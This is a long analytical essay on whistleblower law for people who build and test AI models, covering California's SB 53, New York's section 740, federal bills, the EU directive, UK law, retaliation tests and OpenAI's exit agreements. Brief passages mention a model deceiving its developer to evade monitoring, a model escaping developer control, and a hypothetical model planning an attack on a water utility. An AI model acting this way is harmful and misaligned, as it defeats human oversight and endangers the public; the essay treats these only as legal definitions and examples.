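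New York passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the making of California's law, reports that New York will rely on section 740 to protect AI employees instead of writing a narrower rule for them. As a result, an engineer in New York can have more protection than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

### California's law for frontier developers

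SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced ones. The law applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

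In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. Yet Anthropic, in a letter supporting the bill, had described it as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Some employees may not know whether the law protects them, because its coverage depends on how much computing power their company used to train a model, and the company might not publish that figure.

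#### Who counts as a covered employee

Section 1107 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
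- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone in information security helps to protect model weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a company's staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then employees have to judge for themselves whether they are protected before they speak.

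#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee may report that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

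These conditions exclude some alarming cases, such as the attack on a water utility that Dana, the imaginary tester, got a model to plan. A human attacker would be directing that model, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that SB 53 does not cover cyberattacks directed by humans, whatever their scale. Dana's warning would qualify only if the attack involved something like a chemical weapon. The institute also notes that several smaller disasters caused by one model might not count as a single incident.

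Section 1107.1 (also on FindLaw) protects a report that the developer's activities "pose" a danger, so an employee can speak before anyone is hurt. The Public Press reports that employees usually have protection only after harm has occurred, but this seems to be a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but they help determine who is a covered employee, not which reports are protected.

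The employee still needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is large enough, which is hard to judge for a new technology. Tracy Rosenberg of the transparency group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July 2026 escape to Hugging Face's systems would have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

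Reports of lawbreaking are easier to make because SB 53 created new legal duties for developers. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. Any employee, covered or not, can report a breach of these rules under section 1102.5.

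Bullock and Arnold imagine a company that publicly misdescribes a dangerous model's test results. California law now partly settles this case. An employee of a frontier developer there could report the false description if it concerned a catastrophic risk, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The employee would have a clearer claim if they reported the misleading statement than if they reported the dangerous model.

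#### Who may hear the report

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law's whistleblower section does not expressly protect reports to the press, a professor or an outside evaluator.

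OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, nine months after SB 53 took effect. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says OpenAI dismissed him for talking to METR. Korbak was probably a covered employee, and the law would probably have protected him if he had reported a catastrophic danger to his manager or the Attorney General. It would not have protected what he told METR, because METR is a private non-profit and not one of the listed recipients.

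#### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation and any action it takes. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. A director can therefore learn of a concern without relying on the team it is about.

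Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law overall but counts the secure channel and the duty to tell employees their rights as progress. The Institute for Law & AI found that employees may use the channel in good faith but are protected from retaliation only if they meet the stricter standard of "reasonable cause to believe". Someone with an honest but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under the section if the company identified and dismissed them. The institute expects companies will often be able to identify reporters, and the law does not expressly forbid them to try.

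An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees. A judge can also issue an injunction, which could block a dismissal while the case continues. When deciding whether to issue one, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from using their rights. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so most of the deterrent has to come from employees' own lawsuits.

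### What the last amendments removed

For most of 2025, SB 53 protected more people than it later did. In July its text covered employees and contractors of large developers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It also barred a developer from using contracts to stop outside firms that assess catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from disclosing information to the authorities or the developer. That clause might have helped an evaluator such as METR.

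The 2 September version of the bill protected "employees and contractors", according to a California Legislature analysis. Amendments on 5 September removed contractors, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the amendments, only employees with responsibility for safety incidents were protected when reporting catastrophic danger. The legislature passed the bill about a week later.

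The final text widened the law in one respect by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, in the July text, to more than 50. But under the July text, an employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe only that the developer's activities posed such a risk. The final text requires reasonable cause to believe that they pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from such a risk, which is harder to show.

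It is unclear who asked for the narrower coverage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his staff declined to name those involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, said companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity. He added that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. The expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened recommended broader coverage, for contractors and third parties as well as employees.

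The worry about trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors from SB 53. The law protects reports to government and to people inside the company, not to newspapers or competitors, and it exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from the state's public records law. Gandhi's concern about unfair use is stronger, since giving another group the right to sue brings some unfounded claims. But contractors who test models see the same failures as employees do, and companies can drop contractors more easily.

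### The bills in Congress

No general federal law protects private-sector workers who warn of a danger. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. As introduced, it would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was about that kind of security risk.

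In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues think this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also consider the amendment stronger than the original bill because it protects contractors as well as employees.

A third proposal is part of the Great American AI Act, a much larger bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft on 4 June 2026. It has its own whistleblower protections but would also block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

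None of these protections appears to have become law by early December 2026. There is no known vote on S. 1792 in either chamber, and Sayidali and colleagues still described the Great American AI Act as a draft in August. The defence bill was also unfinished, and the text dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is still a bill. The Grassley and Coons amendment will protect people only if the version that both chambers pass and the president signs includes it.

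#### The case for them

Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress, which passed Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank after disasters, should act before one this time. They also think employees should be able to report concerns to the government safely without first having to identify a broken law. Newsom's expert group, quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), made a similar point.

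The federal standard would also be easier to meet than SB 53's, because it sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the model to cause the harm in one of several listed ways. Dana's warning about the water utility could qualify. The proposals would protect both internal and external reports, so an employee who went only to a manager would be covered, unlike Somers. They would also bar employers from requiring staff to agree in advance to arbitration, a private process that keeps disputes out of court and usually out of public view.

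The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, railways and the car industry. It reports that those laws cover contractors as well as employees and allow both to report safety hazards before anyone is hurt. If so, the bills would give AI workers roughly the same protection that workers in other dangerous industries already have.

#### The objections

The trade groups that opposed SB 53's whistleblower section raised two objections that also apply to the federal bills. They argued that a special rule for one industry creates confusion, and that protection should cover only reports of lawbreaking because the law gives everyone a clear line. They added that in research, experts may disagree considerably about which actions are risky. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that a vague definition of catastrophic risk leaves room for subjective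 judgements by whistleblowers.

The objection about vagueness has some force, since two competent engineers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. But these laws only stop a company from punishing an engineer for reporting a reasonable belief. They do not make the company liable because an engineer called its model risky. If a reasonable warning turns out to be wrong, the company usually loses some time and perhaps some confidentiality. A rule limited to lawbreaking would be clearer, but it would mostly protect reports about paperwork and false statements, as SB 53 does for employees outside its safety roles.

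The objection to singling out one industry is weaker, because American whistleblower law already consists mostly of rules for particular industries. It is an argument for a general law like New York's. Congress could pass one, but none of the three proposals is a general law.

The Great American AI Act has drawn much broader opposition, mostly over its other provisions. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

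Whistleblowers could both gain and lose if federal protections came with the three-year block on state laws. If the block removed SB 53's duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, most of the new violations that California employees can now report would no longer be violations, even if the section on retaliation survived as employment law. Whether whistleblowers gained overall would depend on how many people the federal protections covered and which reports they allowed.

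### Europe

The European Union's Directive 2019/1937 covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including self-employed contractors, shareholders, non-executive directors, volunteers and unpaid trainees. It also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Under its preamble, no longer using a volunteer's services can be a form of retaliation. Labenz's services were ended in this way.

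The directive is narrower about what people may report, covering only breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Breaches include acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without violating its wording, and people may also report a reasonable suspicion of a breach that is very likely to happen. The directive does not cover dangers that no EU rule addresses, though member states may protect more reports under their own laws.

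The EU's AI Act reduced that gap through Article 87, which applies the directive to reports of breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. If a company releases such a model knowing that its safeguards don't work, it may be breaking one of those duties. An employee or tester who reasonably believes this can report it as a breach of law without proving that a disaster is likely.

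The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Until August 2026, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act had protection only if the report also concerned an area the directive already covered.

A person can report either through an internal channel or to an authority. Someone who goes public is usually protected only if they first reported to an authority and received no adequate response in time, or if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. A contract can't waive these rights. Compensation and procedure vary by country because each member state writes its own law to implement the directive.

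### The United Kingdom

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers reports on a wide range of subjects. A worker may disclose information if they reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger can be lawful, can threaten only one person, and need not have harmed anyone yet. Staff at Google DeepMind in London could therefore report many safety concerns with legal protection that an engineer in California would lack.

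A report to the employer qualifies for protection most easily. A report to a regulator on an official list needs somewhat better grounds. A report to anyone else, such as an outside expert or journalist, is protected only if the worker also acts reasonably, does not act for personal gain, and, in most cases, has already raised the matter with the employer or has good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. An agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

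The act's main limit is that it protects only "workers". The term includes employees, agency staff and many people who personally perform services under a contract, but generally not volunteers or people genuinely in business for themselves. Courts have sometimes read the term more broadly. In *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), the UK Supreme Court extended protection to a judge who had no contract, because excluding her would have breached her human rights. A volunteer AI tester could try a similar argument but, unlike a judge, does not hold a paid public office.

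### An unpaid tester under each law

Suppose someone in Labenz's position is testing a frontier model for a private company in December 2026, without pay. He tells two outside experts, and then one of the company's directors, that the model's controls are failing. Neither he nor the company breaks any law. The company removes him from the project.

| Law | Is he covered? | Does his subject qualify? | Can he tell the director? | Can he tell the experts? |
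|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | No | Probably | No |
| Dodd-Frank | No | No | Only if he also tells the SEC | No |
| California 1102.5 | No | No | Probably | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Only if the danger is catastrophic | Probably | No |
| New York 740 | Probably not | Possibly | Probably | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Only if he reasonably suspects a breach | Depends on national law | No |
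| UK act | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Possibly |

None of these laws clearly protects him, because a claim needs a yes in each of the first two columns and for the recipient concerned. In the United States, his lack of pay is a serious obstacle. New York's definition of an employee requires "wages or other remuneration", and its extension to contractors covers people a business has engaged for work. He could argue that early access to a valuable model was a kind of payment, but a court might well disagree. California's presumption of employment also applies only to paid services.

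Pay could determine whether the law protects a tester. A paid tester in New York would probably count as a contractor under section 740, and one in California might count as an employee. An unpaid tester who ran the same tests and posted in the same Slack channel could have no legal protection.

What Labenz reported could also fall outside New York's law, depending on what he said. The law requires a substantial and specific danger. His main worry was the next model, not GPT-4, and a prediction about a system that nobody has built is not very specific. A tester who said that the present model would help people make a nerve agent would have a much stronger case.

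The federal proposals might not protect an unpaid tester either. The defence amendment's extension to contractors would cover many outside testers, but someone who works without pay, perhaps with only a confidentiality agreement, may not count as a contractor. Congress could settle this by explicitly including volunteers, as the EU directive does.

The EU directive comes closest to protecting him. It covers volunteers, and his report could qualify even though the company had broken no law, provided he had reasonable grounds to believe it had. Since August 2026 he could cite the duty to mitigate systemic risks. But if he thought the company was acting lawfully, he would be reporting a danger rather than a breach, and the directive would not apply. A private conversation with a director may not count as using the company's internal channel, so he would be safer using that channel or writing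 to the AI Office. He would also need a strong enough connection to an EU country for its courts to hear the case, which an American testing for an American company would probably lack.

In Britain, the subject of his report and his conversation with the director would pose few obstacles to legal protection, but he probably would not count as a worker. If he did, his talks with the experts might also be protected, because he had already raised the problem with the company's staff.

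Nearly everywhere else, his talks with the experts are the weakest part of his position. Even if a law protected his report to the director, the company could still argue that it had removed him for what he told the experts. British law protects a worker who discloses information to a lawyer while seeking legal advice, and in the United States such conversations are normally confidential. But few lawyers could have told Labenz what he wanted to know, which was whether his alarm about the model made sense.

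## How can retaliation be told apart from enforcing confidentiality?

A person who warns someone that an AI model is dangerous usually has to say what the model did. The company often treats that information as confidential, so the same email can be both a safety warning and a breach of contract.

### What the company may fairly protect

AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than most employers, because a leaked training method can't be made secret again and the details of a weak safeguard can help criminals. A document that an employee sends to an outside expert in good faith could still leak if the expert's laptop isn't secure, and the company can't check how the expert stores it without knowing the expert has it.

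The law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that ignores leaks by well-meaning staff may later struggle to sue a thief. Customers and partners also share information on the condition that the company keeps it confidential.

Safety staff often need access to unreleased models and security reports. No monitoring system would catch every misuse of that access, so the company has to rely on their judgement. ABC News reported that, after the October 2026 dismissals, OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Exempting anyone who mentions safety from confidentiality rules would be easy to abuse, because almost any fact about a model is somehow relevant to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner himself urged OpenAI in a memo to guard its secrets better, and a company that took his advice would sometimes have to discipline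 people who meant well.

All this justifies a strict confidentiality rule, but not enforcing it only against critics. A manager who says they have lost trust in an employee may mean that the employee might leak secrets, or that the employee might take criticism to the board.

### What a retaliation claim has to show

An employee who sues generally has to show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew about it, that the employer then harmed them, and that the disclosure helped cause the harm.

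If a law protects the message the company objected to, punishing the employee for sending it is retaliation, even if the company calls it a breach of confidentiality. Under Article 21 of the EU directive, people who follow its reporting rules are not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was necessary to reveal a breach. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prevents trade secret lawsuits against people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate suspected lawbreaking. That immunity does not by itself stop an employer from dismissing them.

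The harder cases involve two messages. Dana, the imaginary tester, emailed an executive and also talked to a friend who studies attacks on water systems. Suppose the law protects the email but not the conversation, and the company says it dismissed her for the conversation. She then has to show that the email was also a reason. Aschenbrenner is in a similar position because he sent a memo to the board and a different document to outside researchers. So is Nathan Labenz, who spoke to a director and to several experts.

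### How much the employee must prove

Some laws require the report to be a "but-for" cause of the dismissal, meaning the company would have kept the employee without the report. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in 2013 to retaliation claims under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Dana loses under this rule if the company would have dismissed her over the conversation even without the report.

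California's whistleblower law requires less, as Justice Kruger (2022) explained for a unanimous state supreme court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in a chain of home improvement stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades that customers hadn't ordered, so that the store would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline anonymously and told the supervisor he refused to take part. PPG investigated and eventually ended the practice, but the supervisor stayed in charge of Lawson and later recommended firing him. Lawson had also often missed his sales targets.

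The trial court ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that the company's stated reason, his poor performance, was a pretext. Kruger held that he did not need to show this. An employee must show that retaliation was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision, even if the employer also had a genuine and lawful reason. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons". SB 53, California's law for frontier developers, uses the same two steps.

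The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a nearly identical test. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were independent. He told his supervisor that two trading desk leaders were pressing him to support their business strategy. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint, and he won $903,300 at trial. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that it had to find retaliatory intent.

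In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not have to prove retaliatory intent, which it took to mean something like hostility. A manager without a grudge can still break the law by dismissing someone because their report has become inconvenient. Kruger had written that California's law does require retaliatory intent. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because she did not define intent as hostility, and Justice Alito wrote separately in Murray's case that a whistleblower must still show intent to discriminate.

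Murray's case then went back to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the court rejected that wording, with one judge dissenting, because a report must actually help cause the dismissal. If a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower, the report has affected how the dismissal came about but may have played no part in the reason for it. Courts in ten other federal circuits had used the broader wording, and Kruger quoted it too, so the same evidence may help a whistleblower more in California than in New York.

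The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Jarvis (2026) reported in *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case* that a federal judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026. By then, about 14 years had passed since UBS dismissed Murray, even though Congress designed the legal test to favour employees.

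Under Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, someone who shows that they made a qualifying report and then suffered harm does not have to prove that the report caused the harm. The court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for its action. This helps most when the whistleblower has little evidence, because the employer usually holds the records.

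Suppose a judge is satisfied that Dana's email played some part in her dismissal, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her over the conversation alone.

| Rule | What the employee proves | What the employer proves | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | The company would have kept her if she had not reported | Nothing, though it usually has to give a lawful reason | The company wins |
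| Contributing factor | The report helped cause the dismissal | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway | Dana wins |
| EU Article 21 | She reported and then suffered harm | It had duly justified grounds | Depends on how the national court treats mixed reasons |

Courts do not assign a fixed percentage to "clear and convincing" evidence, but a 60% probability is well below that standard. The burden of proof can therefore determine the outcome even when nobody disputes the facts.

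### When the warning is itself the secret

Under the federal test, the Supreme Court asks whether the employer would have done the same to "an otherwise identical employee" who had made no protected report. The test works well when the report can be separated from the breach. If Dana had attached the company's training code to her warning, a court could ask whether she would have lost her job for sending the code alone.

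But Dana told her friend that the model would plan an attack on a water utility. The breach consisted entirely of that warning, so it can't be judged separately from it.

A more useful comparison is with someone who leaks good news. Suppose a colleague tells a similar friend that the same unreleased model has passed a very hard exam. That is also confidential, and a rival might find it more useful than Dana's finding. If managers laugh off that leak but dismiss Dana, they probably objected to the criticism as well as the breach of confidentiality. The comparison would be fairer if Dana had described the failure without explaining how to reproduce it, since a criminal can do more with a method of attack than with an exam score.

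California law requires the employer's reasons to be "independent", which a company would find difficult to show if its only complaint is about a protected message. The federal text does not include that word, and the difference may matter here.

### Evidence that separates the two

Timing is the easiest evidence to find and to overrate. UBS dismissed Murray soon after a strong performance review, so his complaints were one of the few things known to have changed. Timing helped Lawson less because his ratings seem to have fallen before he complained. In a confidentiality case, when the company discovered the breach matters as much as when the employee gave the warning. If the company knew about the sharing for six months and acted only after a critical memo, it needs to explain the delay. If it discovered the sharing the day before the dismissal, the timing is as consistent with ordinary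 enforcement as with retaliation.

The wording of a confidentiality rule shows how much choice the company had in deciding whether someone broke it. "Get written approval before sending test results to anyone outside" is hard to misread, but if the rule is "Use good judgement with sensitive material", a manager can decide afterwards who broke it.

Even when a rule is clear, nobody may follow it. If managers regularly saw staff send drafts to outside researchers and said nothing, an employee could reasonably think it was allowed. But managers can't tolerate sharing they never heard about, so an employee who relies on past practice needs to show that someone senior knew.

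It also matters who made the decision. Lawson's supervisor, whose scheme he had reported, helped end his employment. In Murray's trial, the jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person with the final say or anyone who contributed to the decision, even by declining to argue for keeping him. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about Murray's report had affected the decision because of it. Under that approach, a compliance officer's honesty doesn't necessarily clear the company. If Piet reported Dana's conversation because he resented her criticism of the launch, his motive could matter even though someone else dismissed her.

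A company that first cites a leak and later cites poor performance invites suspicion that neither was the real reason. Adding detail to the original explanation does not raise the same suspicion. Because companies often say little in public, comparing a dismissal letter with a later court filing is more useful than comparing two press statements.

### Twenty people and three dismissals

How the company treated other people who did the same thing can be the strongest evidence of all, but it is easy to misuse.

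Suppose 20 employees shared similar documents with outsiders. Three of them had criticised the company's safety work, and the company dismissed exactly those three. There are 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 ways to choose three people from 20, so a random choice would have had a 1 in 1,140 chance of picking exactly the three critics.

The low probability that random dismissals would fall on the three critics is a reason to reject random selection. It isn't the probability that the company is innocent, because a company that cared only about secrecy wouldn't choose at random either, but would dismiss the people whose sharing was most serious. If the three critics sent out unreleased test results and the other 17 people sent reading lists, it would dismiss those three every time.

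The figure therefore depends on how many people did something as serious as the critics did. If *m* people did, including the three critics, and the company picks three of them without regard to their opinions, the chance that it picks the three critics is 1 in *m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/6.

| People whose sharing was equally serious | Chance of dismissing exactly the three critics |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,140 |
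| 10 | 1 in 120 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | Certain |

Critics may well share more sensitive material than their colleagues, because someone with an alarming result has more reason to seek outside advice. But managers who dislike a critic may also judge that person's document more harshly. One way to check is to remove the names from all 20 documents and ask an outside reviewer to rank them by sensitivity. The reviewer would also need to know who received each document, since the risk of sharing it depends on the recipient.

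The company may also have searched only the critics' email. It would then have found three breaches and could truthfully say that it dismissed everyone it caught. Comparing the people caught would miss the unfair treatment, which lies in the choice of whom to investigate. Mowshowitz describes Aschenbrenner's account as a "fishing expedition" to find a reason to dismiss him.

### What is public in the three cases

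Outsiders have very little of this evidence for Labenz, Aschenbrenner or the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

| Evidence | Labenz | Aschenbrenner | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | He had told staff he would take his concern further; the date of the peer report is missing | The dismissal came after his memo to the board; the date OpenAI learned of the sharing is missing | About a month after METR's report; the date the investigation began is missing |
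| Wording of the rule | Missing | Missing | Missing, though OpenAI calls its policies clear |
| Past tolerance | Missing | He says such sharing was normal | They say their conduct was normal |
| Treatment of others | Missing | One colleague lost his job over alleged leaks; nothing is known of people who shared and stayed | Missing |
| Who decided | The staff he had criticised told him; any other role is unknown | Missing | The head of safety told Korbak; who decided is unknown |
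| Changed reasons | None known | He says OpenAI privately cited the memo; OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure | The public explanation stayed much the same |

In Labenz's case, the fellow tester's report and his own confidentiality terms would help most, and neither is public.

Aschenbrenner's account contains the most direct evidence of retaliation. If OpenAI told him that, without the memo, it would only have warned him again, then the memo was a but-for cause of his dismissal, which is enough to prove causation even under the strictest rule. Notes from the dismissal meeting could largely settle what OpenAI told him. He would still need a law that protected the memo. Mowshowitz also lists Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, which suggests a possible motive unrelated to secrecy or whistleblowing, disloyalty to Altman.

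OpenAI's explanation for the October dismissals stayed consistent, which counts slightly in its favour. According to CBS News, its first statement had already cited broken trust and a pattern of misconduct, so the "breach of trust" it cited on 9 October was not a new reason. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the claim that confidential information went to an outside safety organisation came from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

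Each of the three also needs a different comparison. Korbak should be compared with other staff who dealt with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. If they sent similar material in similar ways and kept their jobs, his account becomes much stronger. Balesni should be compared with people who negotiated safety commitments with other companies, and Wang with anyone who opened a message meant for someone else and reported the mistake. Even a striking difference in treatment would leave a legal claim incomplete, because Korbak and colleagues do not identify a particular protected report that OpenAI punished.

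## Do company policies and reporting channels protect the people who use them?

A court can compensate an insider only after the harm has happened. Until then, people who build or test AI models depend on their contracts and on what the company promises anyone who raises a concern.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because, he later wrote, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement not to disparage it. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Kokotajlo says the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear that he would lose his vested equity (the equity he had already earned) within 60 days if he refused.

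He refused, although the equity was worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He said at the time that he was not sure what he might want to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to remain able to say it. Even after he refused, the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could say.

OpenAI's exit terms were unusually broad. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who saw the agreement. She wrote that it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. That secrecy helps explain how the terms stayed in place, apparently from 2017. People who signed could not warn their colleagues, so outsiders learned about the agreement only when somebody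 turned down the money.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, also refused to sign. By his account, the company dismissed him shortly before he would have earned equity worth close to a million dollars, and offered him the equity if he signed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI was at least offering Aschenbrenner equity he did not yet own, whereas it was threatening to take away equity that Kokotajlo already owned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

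#### How the company reversed course

Kokotajlo described his refusal in a comment on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2024, and Piper published her investigation on 17 May. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and called it one of the few things that had embarrassed him as head of OpenAI.

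Vox then obtained documents that cast doubt on this, including incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that Altman had signed. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that other senior executives had also signed such documents. Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers. He may not have read the clause, but a chief executive is responsible for reading such papers as well as approving them.

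OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from the clauses they had already signed, except where the clause also bound OpenAI.

OpenAI may well never have taken a share from anyone, but the threat was effective, since nearly everyone seems to have signed. AIWI cites an estimate of more than 500 signers, five of whom have said publicly that OpenAI released them. The others may have seen no reason to announce it. AIWI also repeats the legal publication Lawfare's point that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so another developer could propose similar terms.

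Anthropic's standard severance agreements had similar terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June, would not enforce the old ones, and would let anyone who had signed them say that they had.

#### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC. Their letter, which the Washington Post obtained, alleged that the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. It also alleged that the agreements made workers waive their right to federal whistleblower payments, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms,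 according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*.

Her reply leaves part of the complaint unanswered. Besides non-disparagement clauses, which restrict criticism, the letter objected to confidentiality terms that made no exception for reports of securities violations. A policy that allows such reports does little to protect employees whose contracts appear to forbid them. Five senators wrote to Altman about the terms that month. The SEC has not disclosed whether it took any action.

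#### The terms now

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In a survey for the index, OpenAI said that the confidentiality clauses in its current contracts can limit some public disclosures but make exceptions for reports inside the company or to regulators. It also said that it uses non-disparagement agreements only in specific cases where both sides accept the same restriction.

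Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed when she left. She later published a memoir, and an emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote it or disparage Meta. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Her dispute isn't about AI safety, but a Meta engineer who wanted to warn about a model would have reason to read their own exit agreement carefully.

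### Four requests and an objection

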